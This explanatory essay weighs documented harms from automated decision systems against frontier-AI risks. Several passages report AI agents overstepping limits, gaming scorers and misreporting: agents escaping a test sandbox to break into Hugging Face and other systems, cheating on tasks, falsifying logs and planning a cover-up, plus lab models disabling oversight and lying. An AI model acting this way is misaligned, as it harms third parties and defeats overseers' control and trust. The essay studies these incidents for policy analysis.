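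A better reason to start with documented harm is that people can learn from it. In 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, a company that hired online English tutors. A rejected applicant had reapplied with the same details but a later date of birth, and the company had offered her an interview. The commission alleged that the software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, more than 200 qualified applicants in all. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. Because the two applications differed only in date of birth, comparing them isolated the cause about as well as an experiment could. Records also let people check whether a fix worked. Obermeyer and colleagues could say how much bias their change to the health-risk score removed because they had measured the bias beforehand.

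Some of the evidence campaigners cite is much weaker. A Lawfare contributor faults Denmark's fraud-detection algorithm because its leads make up only 13 per cent of the cases Copenhagen investigates. That figure roughly indicates how much the city relies on the algorithm, but not how often the algorithm is wrong.

Even excellent records cover only what has already happened. The economist Kaushik Basu makes this point with Bertrand Russell's chickens: in Basu, in *How to stop the AI apocalypse*, they grow used to a pat every morning, until the day the farmer wrings their necks. The problem also has a statistical form. Suppose that n similar deployments of a technology pass without a catastrophe, and that each had the same independent chance p of causing one. The probability of such a clean record is

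(1 − p)ⁿ

which falls below 5 per cent only when p is larger than roughly 3/n. A thousand quiet deployments therefore rule out, at the usual level of confidence, only risks above about 0.3 per cent each. That might be tolerable for a billing error, but it would be alarming for a disaster that could kill millions. If the next model can do things its predecessors could not, it is not a similar deployment, and the calculation does not apply to it at all.

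Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* replies that new risks usually look more like old ones than people acknowledge, and that the useful interventions are less novel too. Its writers come to AI from environmental debates and claim no technical expertise. Kasirzadeh makes a related point about aviation, where basic early inspections grew into strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. Aviation could learn that way because investigators were still alive to study the wreckage after each crash. Her reply is convincing for most AI risks, but not for a failure too large to recover from, which is the kind that worries extinction researchers.

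Frontier systems have also begun to leave detailed records. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describes a 91-page report on the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Investigators could read tens of thousands of messages that OpenAI's agents had left on secret message boards. Few people who challenge a benefits decision get such a full account of how it was made. Anyone who prefers to start with systems already in use because the evidence is good should now include some frontier incidents for the same reason.

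### Why a model's test results are not enough

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe argued for looking beyond the model in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They were responding to the 2016 agenda-setting paper by Amodei and colleagues, which treated accidents as harmful behaviour that designers did not intend and divided the subject into five research problems. These include reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way nobody wanted, and distributional shift, in which conditions in use differ from those in training. Raji and Dobbe found that this vocabulary described a range of real incidents, but concluded that a fuller explanation of how systems and their safeguards fail would also have to include the people and organisations around the software. A definition based on designers' intentions can miss cases like Robodebt, in which the calculator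 did what its designers intended.

A short calculation explains why good test results cannot make a system safe everywhere. Suppose a fraud score flags 90 per cent of fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of honest ones, and performs equally well in every office. If a share b of the claims is fraudulent, the share of flags that are correct is

0.9b / (0.9b + 0.05(1 − b))

In an office where one claim in ten is fraudulent, 67 per cent of the model's flags are correct. In an office where only one claim in 200 is fraudulent, 8 per cent of the same model's flags are correct. Out of 10,000 claims, the second office would flag 45 fraudsters and about 498 honest people. What happens to those honest people also depends on the office, which might telephone them or stop their payments until they prove their innocence.

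Real models also often lose accuracy when used somewhere new. Epic, an American supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021, *JAMA Internal Medicine*) tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. It was considerably less accurate than Epic had reported.

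The setting also matters when people misuse general-purpose models. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a phishing email can read just like an ordinary one. The malicious part is the linked web page or attachment, which the model that drafted the email may have no access to. They therefore think most defences against this kind of misuse belong outside the model, for example in email filters.

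*Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, applies the argument to jobs. The author calls the belief that developers can finish safety work before they release a product the "factory-gate fallacy". The essay compares AI with nine safety-critical industries, and the author says an AI model helped with most of the comparisons, so they deserve some caution. The banking comparison is persuasive. In guidance issued in 2011, American regulators expected any bank that relied on a quantitative model to manage the risk that the model was wrong or misused, even if a vendor had built it. They also expected the bank to have people independent of the model's builders challenge it.

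Some dangers, however, do show up in a model before anyone uses it. A developer can test in a laboratory whether a model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in widely used software. That ability matters whichever customers eventually get the model. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the test before release is also the last chance to hold it back. Some research also needs access that is mostly available inside the developers, as the cybersecurity essay concedes about interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

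People who see safety as a property of the whole system can reply that a capability test also depends on its setting, because the result varies with the tools, time and instructions that the testers supply. Methods for measuring safety are also immature, and *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) describes an urgent need for better ways to measure the safety of advanced AI. The Hugging Face agents escaped OpenAI's test environment, so their surroundings plainly mattered. But examining the model only after customers had received it would have been too late.

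Testing a model's capabilities and examining a system in use serve different purposes. A worrying result on a capability test is a reason for concern about every later use of the model. But if the result is reassuring, nearly everything that matters to a benefit claimant or a job applicant is still unknown, such as what happens after the system flags someone and who can overrule the flag.

### Old mistakes with newer models

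A Lawfare contributor warns that governments which ignore the lessons of existing systems will "repeat the same mistakes". Arkansas did so after legal challenges to its home-care algorithm. The state introduced a new system in which health officials had to check the algorithm's assessments and modify them where necessary, but arbitrary cuts continued. A 71-year-old disabled woman who sued over her cuts said she had gone hungry and missed medical appointments. The officials' checks did not change the system's purpose, which was still to save money by reducing support. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who brought the original case, said that trying to fix an algorithm sometimes distracts from the underlying policy.

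*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, provides the most systematic support for this argument. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The definition excludes debt calculators, which predict nothing. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages for real examples and studied eight consequential ones closely, including COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They found that the same criticisms applied to all eight, and argued that redesign would not easily remove them. The last column below extends their reasoning to more capable models, which they did not study.

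| Recurring flaw | What goes wrong | Would a more capable model cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions, bad decisions | Knowing what will happen does not reveal what an intervention would change | No, without evidence on interventions |
| Wrong target | The data record a proxy, such as arrests in place of crimes | Rarely, until someone records something better |
| Training data unlike the setting | The people or conditions have changed | Partly |
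| Limits of prediction | Much of what shapes a person's future is not in the data | Perhaps a little |
| Unequal performance across groups | The model errs more often about some people than others | Partly |
| Poor means of challenge | Proper appeals use up the time and money the software was meant to save | No |
| Strategic behaviour | People change what they do once a score depends on it | No |

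The gap between predicting and deciding is the least obvious of these. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that one of the models had associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because the hospitals sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to send asthmatics home would have taken away the care that was keeping them alive. A modern general-purpose model might produce this explanation, but it could not predict from those records alone how asthmatics would fare without the extra care.

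There is also good evidence that some outcomes are hard to predict with any technique. Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 research teams detailed data on several thousand American families and asked them to predict six outcomes, including a child's grades and whether the family would face eviction. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple model that used four facts about each family. Later methods may do somewhat better, but an agency that buys a stronger model to predict such outcomes from similar records has little reason to expect a large improvement.

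Companies may be repeating another old mistake by installing systems before anyone has the job of overseeing them. According to figures cited in the cybersecurity essay, 70 per cent of banking firms use AI agents in some way, and fewer than 12 per cent describe their governance strategy as well defined and resourced. These are the firms' own descriptions, and a vague strategy does not prove that customers have been harmed.

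Some frontier failures fit this pattern poorly. According to The Nation, some 1,200 agents coordinated the Hugging Face attack and planned how to cover it up, and Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by agents of their own. No minister was trying to save money, and no statute or manager had required the attack. Someone who had studied Robodebt closely would not have predicted the attack.

Breakthrough Journal observes that people who debunk such reports usually blame poor programming, bad security practice or both. It finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but still considers their behavior concerning. Bad security practice is a familiar institutional failure, so the older cases help explain why the agents could get out. They don't explain why the agents tried, and preventing that will take research on the models themselves.

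Müller and Spielkamp propose a more ambitious link between the two subjects. In their view, human rights violations can erode democracy, weakened democracies coordinate badly, and societies that cannot coordinate will be unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as collapse caused by misaligned AI, but give no evidence for this comparison. It is easier to believe the more modest claim that officials who kept legal doubts about debt letters out of a Cabinet proposal would supervise more dangerous systems poorly.

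### Law that exists now, and how late it arrives

Much of the law that applies to automated decisions does not mention AI. The iTutorGroup case rested on a 1967 statute against age discrimination. In Britain, claimants have used ordinary administrative law against Universal Credit, whose software counts the wages that arrive within a fixed monthly period. When payday fell on a weekend and the employer paid early, the software could count two months' wages in one period and none in the next, which left some people worse off overall. Four single mothers went to court, and in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020) the Court of Appeal held that the government's refusal to solve the problem was irrational, a long-established ground for overturning official decisions. The government changed the regulations later that year. The change helped people with monthly pay, but more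 than three years later Lawfare's contributor still described the system as prone to miscalculating income.

Consumer law has produced results too, though slowly. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff followed, searched or publicly accused customers as a result. In December 2023, three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the technology, the commission announced a settlement that barred the company from using it for surveillance for five years.

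That delay is the main weakness of relying on existing law. A lawsuit usually needs a victim who knows or suspects what happened. A court can order refunds, but it cannot undo the months a disabled person spent without proper care. Compensation would hardly count as a remedy for a disaster that kills thousands of people. Enforcement also depends on who is in office. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, the theory behind the surviving claims against Workday, which left more of the enforcement to private plaintiffs.

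Courts can occasionally step in earlier. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined data from many public bodies to pick out people who might commit benefit fraud. The court held that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The campaign groups that brought the case did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone.

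Most proposals from this camp would also make the checks happen earlier. Wang and her co-authors want developers to have to show that a predictive system is not harmful before anyone deploys it. AlgorithmWatch is developing tools for assessing how a system affects fundamental rights. Kasirzadeh wants confidential reporting of near misses, as in aviation, and the Human Rights Watch essay calls for bans where safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough. In most countries, all of these would need new rules or institutions. The claim that remedies exist now is therefore only partly right. There are legal principles, and experience of where they fail, but much of what is needed to prevent harm still has to be created.

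*How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a legal scholar's article in Homeland Security Newswire, suggests building regulation around the interests that need protection. Legislators would start with privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, then work out the duties of any system or organisation that threatens them. The article covers both ends of the debate, citing the Hugging Face attack and a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had heavily used a role-playing chatbot. Existing American rules tend to address one technology at a time, as the 2025 federal law on non-consensual intimate imagery does.

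A draft federal bill that Anthropic was reportedly showing to lawmakers in October 2026 starts instead from the size of the disaster. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Politico's account and calls the bill a bad joke. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Robodebt's unlawful demands totalled more than US$1 billion, but the bill would not cover a repeat because it would have a different cause. These limits are reasonable for an emergency power to stop a release, but a person with a false debt would still depend on the older laws.

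## Why put frontier models first?

People who put frontier models first argue that these models could cause a disaster that no court or government could undo, far larger than any harm a benefits system has caused. They also say that the models are improving faster than lawmakers can respond, and that rules need to reach only a few companies. The available records suggest that frontier models are not doing more damage than automated decision systems today, but the argument depends on how likely a future disaster is and how much anyone can lower that probability. Nobody knows either well, though events in the summer of 2026 made it harder to treat the probability as negligible.

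### The case in 2023

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early, detailed case for putting frontier models first in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They focused on general-purpose models that could threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. They did not think the models of 2023 could do such things, but they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might, because developers could not predict what a more powerful model would be able to do. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computing power, but a particular skill can appear suddenly, and users keep discovering new abilities after release. Connecting a model to a new tool can also extend its abilities without any change to the model.

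This uncertainty was a large part of why they wanted rules on developers as well as on particular uses. A law on AI in hospitals or policing covers organisations that a regulator can identify, but not a criminal who uses the same model at home. Safeguards inside the model help, but users find ways around them. The developer can also lose control of the model. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on public websites.

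Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the risks of current AI "should be urgently addressed", and they presented frontier regulation as an addition to that work that would cover a small number of expensive projects. On their view, both kinds of work can proceed together, although anyone with a fixed budget still has to decide how to divide it.

### How severe are the risks, and how good is the evidence?

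In the second *International AI Safety Report*, which used evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found much better evidence for some severe risks than for others. The evidence was strongest on cyberattacks, since criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI. In a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. A developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions. It was still unclear whether AI had made attacks more frequent or more damaging overall, because the recorded increase could partly reflect better detection. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair flaws first.

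The evidence on biological weapons is harder to interpret. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts in a test of troubleshooting virology procedures. But making a weapon also takes equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. Legal limits make it hard to test whether a model could guide a novice through the whole process, so researchers often study harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. One recent trial found that models without safeguards helped substantially more than the internet alone, while earlier trials had found little or no effect. In 2025 several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

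Some of the biological danger comes from specialised design tools, which a rule for general-purpose models could miss. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools that found safeguards of any kind in only 3 per cent. Anderljung and colleagues left dangerous single-purpose models out of their definition because they thought more targeted laws should cover them. Anyone who puts frontier models first because of biological weapons therefore has reason to worry about these specialised tools too.

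Loss of control is potentially the most severe of these risks, and its likelihood is the most disputed. Bengio and colleagues use the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. Models have shown parts of this behaviour in laboratory tests. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of their actions. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of 2025 could not yet cause a loss of control, but experts disagreed about later systems. Some considered human extinction plausible, while others thought that AI would never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous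 behaviour in time.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) are similarly cautious in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. They treat misuse, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns because these already cause harm. They think catastrophic risks could have far-reaching consequences, but that researchers do not yet understand well enough what would trigger them. So even a group that studies frontier AI need not claim that catastrophe is the most urgent problem now. It can argue for early action on the grounds that people could do little after a catastrophe.

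### Fast-moving models and few developers

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Bengio and colleagues reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gave a more recent doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires an 80 per cent success rate. If a law takes two years to pass, models could by then handle tasks about 11 times as long at the slower rate, or about 50 times as long at the faster one. These are extrapolations, and METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks could not reliably measure lengths above 16 hours.

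Robodebt, by contrast, applied the same averaging for years, yet the authorities did not stop it until 2019. Proponents of frontier work can cite this delay as a reason to start long before any harm appears, but critics can respond that oversight bodies should be repaired first, since the same governments would have to enforce any rules on frontier developers.

The small number of developers makes frontier models look easier to supervise. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the largest training runs will cost more than a billion by 2027 if costs keep growing at their recent rate. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for frontier models in 2025. A government that supervised a dozen companies might address much of the danger at its source, whereas any employer or welfare office can commission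 a scoring model. Concentration also increases the potential harm, because a few models now support applications in health care, finance and education, and a single flaw could cause failures in all of them at once.

But a regulator keeps this advantage only temporarily at any given level of capability. Anderljung and colleagues observed in 2023 that other developers commonly matched new results within one or two years. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Rules on the leading developers therefore give governments and software makers time to strengthen their defences, and the value of the rules depends on whether they use it.

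### A worked comparison

Suppose that a government can afford one of two programmes for a year. Programme A improves automated decisions. Wrongful decisions reach 400,000 people, slightly fewer than Robodebt billed, and the programme prevents a tenth of the harm. If the harm to one person counts as one unit, Programme A saves

0.10 × 400,000 = 40,000 units.

Programme B makes frontier models safer. Let p be the chance of a disaster that year that would kill 10 million people, and count each death as 100 units. The programme lowers the chance by 1 per cent of its original value, from p to 0.99p. On average it saves

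0.01 × p × 10,000,000 × 100 = 10,000,000p units.

The two programmes do equally well when 10,000,000p = 40,000, or p = 0.4 per cent. If the chance of disaster, p, is higher, Programme B saves more on average. But if the safety work lowers that chance by only 0.1 per cent of its original value, p would have to exceed 4 per cent for Programme B to save more.

In general, if Programme A prevents a share a of a harm to N people, and Programme B removes a share r of the chance of a disaster that would kill D people, with each death weighted at w units, the break-even chance is

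p = aN / (rDw)

The weight given to a death matters as much as the effectiveness of the programme. The table shows the break-even chance under different assumptions about Programme B, with Programme A unchanged.

| Units per death | B removes 1% of the chance | B removes 0.1% of the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 0.4% |

The break-even chance varies a thousandfold across the table, and a government cannot currently determine by measurement which cell to use. The weight is a moral judgement about how many false debts are as bad as one death. The share of the risk that a programme removes is in principle a factual matter, but nobody has observed enough cases where a disaster did or did not happen to estimate it. The figures for Programme A could also be badly wrong. If ministers had acted on the legal doubts about averaging in 2014, they would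 have prevented all of Robodebt's harm at very little cost. If Programme A could do as well, it would save 400,000 units, and the break-even chance in the original example would rise from 0.4 to 4 per cent.

The period also matters, because a constant chance of 0.4 per cent a year amounts to about 4 per cent over a decade. Someone who expects a 4 per cent chance of disaster within ten years is therefore close to indifferent between the two programmes in the original example, even though 4 per cent sounds far above the annual break-even figure.

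Uncertainty about p does not automatically justify using a low estimate. Suppose an official thinks p is equally likely to be 0.01 per cent or 5 per cent. The average is about 2.5 per cent, so Programme B saves about 250,000 units in expectation, six times as much as A, even though the official thinks there is an even chance that A is much the better choice. This is why proponents are often unmoved when critics point out how little anyone knows. It also makes the method easy to abuse, because one high guess can dominate the calculation.

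At the break-even point, Programme B has only a 1 in 25,000 chance of preventing a disaster, while Programme A would almost certainly help many people. The two programmes have the same expected value. Someone can still prefer A without making an arithmetic mistake if they reject expected value as the only guide to spending public money. Governments do pay for protection they will probably never need, such as stronger dams and vaccine stockpiles, but they usually have records of past floods or epidemics to help them judge the odds.

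### What happened in 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, without being told to, while the company was running cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and mostly isolated from one another. OpenAI reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and "limited private data". They also copied some private test material into a public dataset, took control of a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The company says the attack did not affect its customers' data or its products. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it also reported limited use of four accounts on outside services.

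Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents took part in the attack, mainly to find out how an automated scorer would grade them. Many had been set tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Most had already obtained the answers they needed by cheating, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their results. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and joined it anyway.

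OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May. Later that month, an OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and unauthorized internet access. In early July, the managers dealing with a related security problem did not know how significant the messages were, and they allowed the tests to resume. An alert on 19 July led investigators to the agents' activity, nearly ten weeks after the first message. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also reached other outside systems.

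Other developers besides OpenAI have lost track of their agents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Nation reports that Meta also disclosed a break-in.

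Within months, these incidents made part of the *International AI Safety Report* out of date. Bengio and colleagues had written that nobody had reported a general-purpose system carrying out a complete cyberattack without human help, and that agents tended to go off track in long, multi-stage operations. In July, hundreds of agents kept an attack going for days by dividing the work and sharing discoveries. The incident also weakened the argument that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time, at least for tests inside a developer's own systems.

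The incident fell well short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the weights of the main model involved. Nobody has observed the further steps that would lead from an attack like this one to millions of deaths, so the incident is not enough to estimate p. But it removes one reason for setting p close to zero, the belief that agents would not attack outside systems unless a person told them to.

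### Guesswork, self-interest and the damage so far

Critics such as Müller and Spielkamp object to multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous number of future lives. The comparison above counts only 10 million people who could be alive today, but it still relies on a guessed probability. Proponents can reply that a government makes a guess even if it doesn't name a figure. If it accepts the other assumptions in the example and funds Programme A because it expects that programme to save more people, it is acting as though p were below 0.4 per cent.

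This reply is right, but it would apply equally to any imaginable disaster. A risk deserves funding only if there is evidence of how the disaster could happen, and the severe risks differ in how much of this evidence exists. Investigators can now study real attacks by AI agents, but the later stages of a loss of control have been described only in scenarios.

A developer who puts the risk near zero because its model passed every test also has weak grounds for that estimate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises frontier developers for relying too heavily on finding no problem at the point of deployment when they argue that a model is safe. Aerospace engineers build that argument from decisions made throughout a system's life, and testing is only one part of it. Bengio and colleagues also report that models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested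 and behave differently.

Some critics suspect that developers promote dramatic risks out of self-interest. Warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability, and *Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. But the paper also argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough, and it discussed requiring developers to obtain licences, which would not obviously benefit those companies. A more serious problem is that the companies hold most of the evidence about the risks.

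The Hugging Face attack is better documented than most. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the basic facts do not depend on OpenAI's word. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its account of what the agents had done (OpenAI, 2026). But the investigation by Wijk and colleagues is less independent than its title suggests. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. They also acknowledged that they made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

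Another problem is that agents had falsified log entries, though only on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. There was also so much material that the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read it, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. METR has since called for deeper independent investigations to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months.

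The best-supported objection is that frontier models have so far done little measured damage. The known losses at Hugging Face are some private data and the companies' cleanup costs. Robodebt unlawfully billed hundreds of thousands of people and caused at least three known suicides. Anyone debating where harm is occurring now should acknowledge that wrongful automated decisions have done far more recorded harm to individuals than the 2026 agent incidents.

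However, the recorded damage is a poor guide to what the agents could have done. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were pursuing a test score, and destroying Hugging Face's data would not have helped them get it. Someone who wanted to cause damage could have caused much more with the same access.

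More reassuringly, a heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, the incident reveals more about careless testing than about the models customers use. But Wijk and colleagues did not check the report's claims, and a criminal who obtained a model's weights could run it without OpenAI's safeguards.

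### Acting before the evidence is complete

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may commit to measures that do not work, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Waiting is especially dangerous when the conclusive evidence would be the disaster itself. Proponents of frontier work conclude that prevention has to begin while the evidence is incomplete.

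The same principle applies to automated decisions. Government lawyers questioned the legality of income averaging before Robodebt had billed anyone, and ministers could have found out then whether the lawyers were right. The lawyers knew what to check, and the remedy was simple. But researchers are still working out what to measure for loss of control, so an early rule on it is more likely to require the wrong thing.

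Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose matching precautions to the kind of harm. For harms that are frequent and spread quickly, they put prompt response and containment first. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, agree in advance on which results would trigger action, and keep the ability to shut a system down. A government can relax such requirements later if they prove unnecessary, although people miss out on the benefits of a useful model while it is delayed.

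Testing can itself do harm if developers do it badly. The Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation that OpenAI was running to decide which safeguards its models needed. In the worked comparison, a programme like that could raise the chance of disaster, and its benefit would then be negative however large p is. Funding for frontier safety therefore has to cover secure test environments and people who act on warnings, as well as the tests.

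Incident reporting is easier to justify than most precautions because it costs little and the case for it does not depend on a high estimate of p. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Without such reports, governments are unlikely to notice that the risk is rising until someone is badly hurt.

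## Which automated systems count as AI in law?

Under European law, whether software is AI depends mainly on how it was built. The definitions in Canada and California depend on the software's role in a decision, and laws on frontier models use the amount of computing power used in training. The same system can therefore be covered by one law and not another. Robodebt's calculator is not AI under the European definition and falls far below every frontier threshold, but it fits Canada's definition of an automated decision system. A definition is under-inclusive if it leaves out cases it should cover given its purpose, and over-inclusive if it covers cases outside that purpose.

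### The European definition, element by element

The European Union's AI Act (2024) binds companies and public bodies. Article 3(1) models its definition of an "AI system" on one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides the definition into seven elements.

| Wording of Article 3(1) | What satisfies it | How much software it excludes |
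|---|---|---|
| "a machine-based system" | Hardware and software | None |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from human control | Very little |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Learning while in use, which is optional | None |
| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | A goal that developers wrote down or that the system picked up from data | Very little |
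| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Use of an AI technique | A great deal |
| "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Almost any useful output | Very little |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Any effect on the world or on other software | Very little |

Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues observe in *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?* (2025) that the first element and the last two apply to most software. A program can have enough autonomy to qualify even if a person types in all the data, provided that it then produces a result nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. The requirement for objectives excludes few systems because objectives can be implicit. A film recommender, for example, may learn what counts as a good suggestion from what people choose to watch.

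Whether a system counts as AI therefore depends mostly on whether it infers. The Commission reads "infers how to" as referring largely to how developers built the system. The ordinary English meaning is broader, since any program that turns an input into an output could be said to infer something. Under Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, machine learning qualifies, and so do "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which a system reasons from facts and rules that experts have encoded. The recital also says the definition should not cover systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

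The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. The Commission published them in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. It promised to update them in light of experience, but its web page for them, *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), showed no revision as of May 2026.

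Meeting the definition brings few duties by itself, and the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. Most of the detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, which the Act identifies by their use, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits, filtering job applicants or scoring people's creditworthiness. But use matters only for software that meets the definition in Article 3(1), so a debt calculator that is not AI falls outside the Act however many people it is used to bill.

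### Rules that people wrote

The two halves of recital 12 are hard to reconcile, because people also write the rules of many logic-based systems. In its guidelines, the Commission's main example of logic-based AI is an early expert system for medical diagnosis, which draws conclusions from rules supplied by doctors. The Commission later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining what makes them different.

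Suppose a housing office has two written rules. Anyone who works fewer than 16 hours a week is a part-time worker, and any part-time worker with a child under five gets priority. An expert system would apply these rules using an inference engine, a general program for combining rules. If a mother works ten hours a week and has a three-year-old, the engine would first classify her as a part-time worker and then give her priority. A programmer could get the same result with one line of code that gives priority to anyone who works fewer than 16 hours a week and has a child under five.

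Both programs give the same result for any given applicant, but the one with the engine is arguably AI because the Commission lists deductive engines and the chaining of rules among AI techniques. The single line of code, by contrast, looks like a rule that people wrote for a machine to execute.

The distinction makes more sense for large systems, which can reach conclusions that none of their developers foresaw. Forty yes-or-no facts about a person can combine in more than a trillion ways, too many to check one by one. But a long program of ordinary if-then statements can have just as many combinations. If drafters are worried about unpredictable output, they would do better to ask how complex a system is than whether it has an inference engine.

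Robodebt is an easier case. People wrote its rules, and it estimated fortnightly pay from average pay over a year. This closely resembles one of the Commission's examples of software too simple to be AI, a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

### When old statistics stop being AI

Scoring models learn from data, but the Commission does not treat all learning software as AI. Its examples of AI include fraud detection systems that developers train on past transactions labelled by people. However, its wording leaves it unclear whether one of the most common kinds of scoring model qualifies.

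Logistic regression is a standard way of turning a weighted sum of facts about a person into a probability. If the sum is s, the estimated probability of fraud is

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

where e is about 2.718. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a sum of −3 gives about 5 per cent. Banks have used this method in credit scoring for decades.

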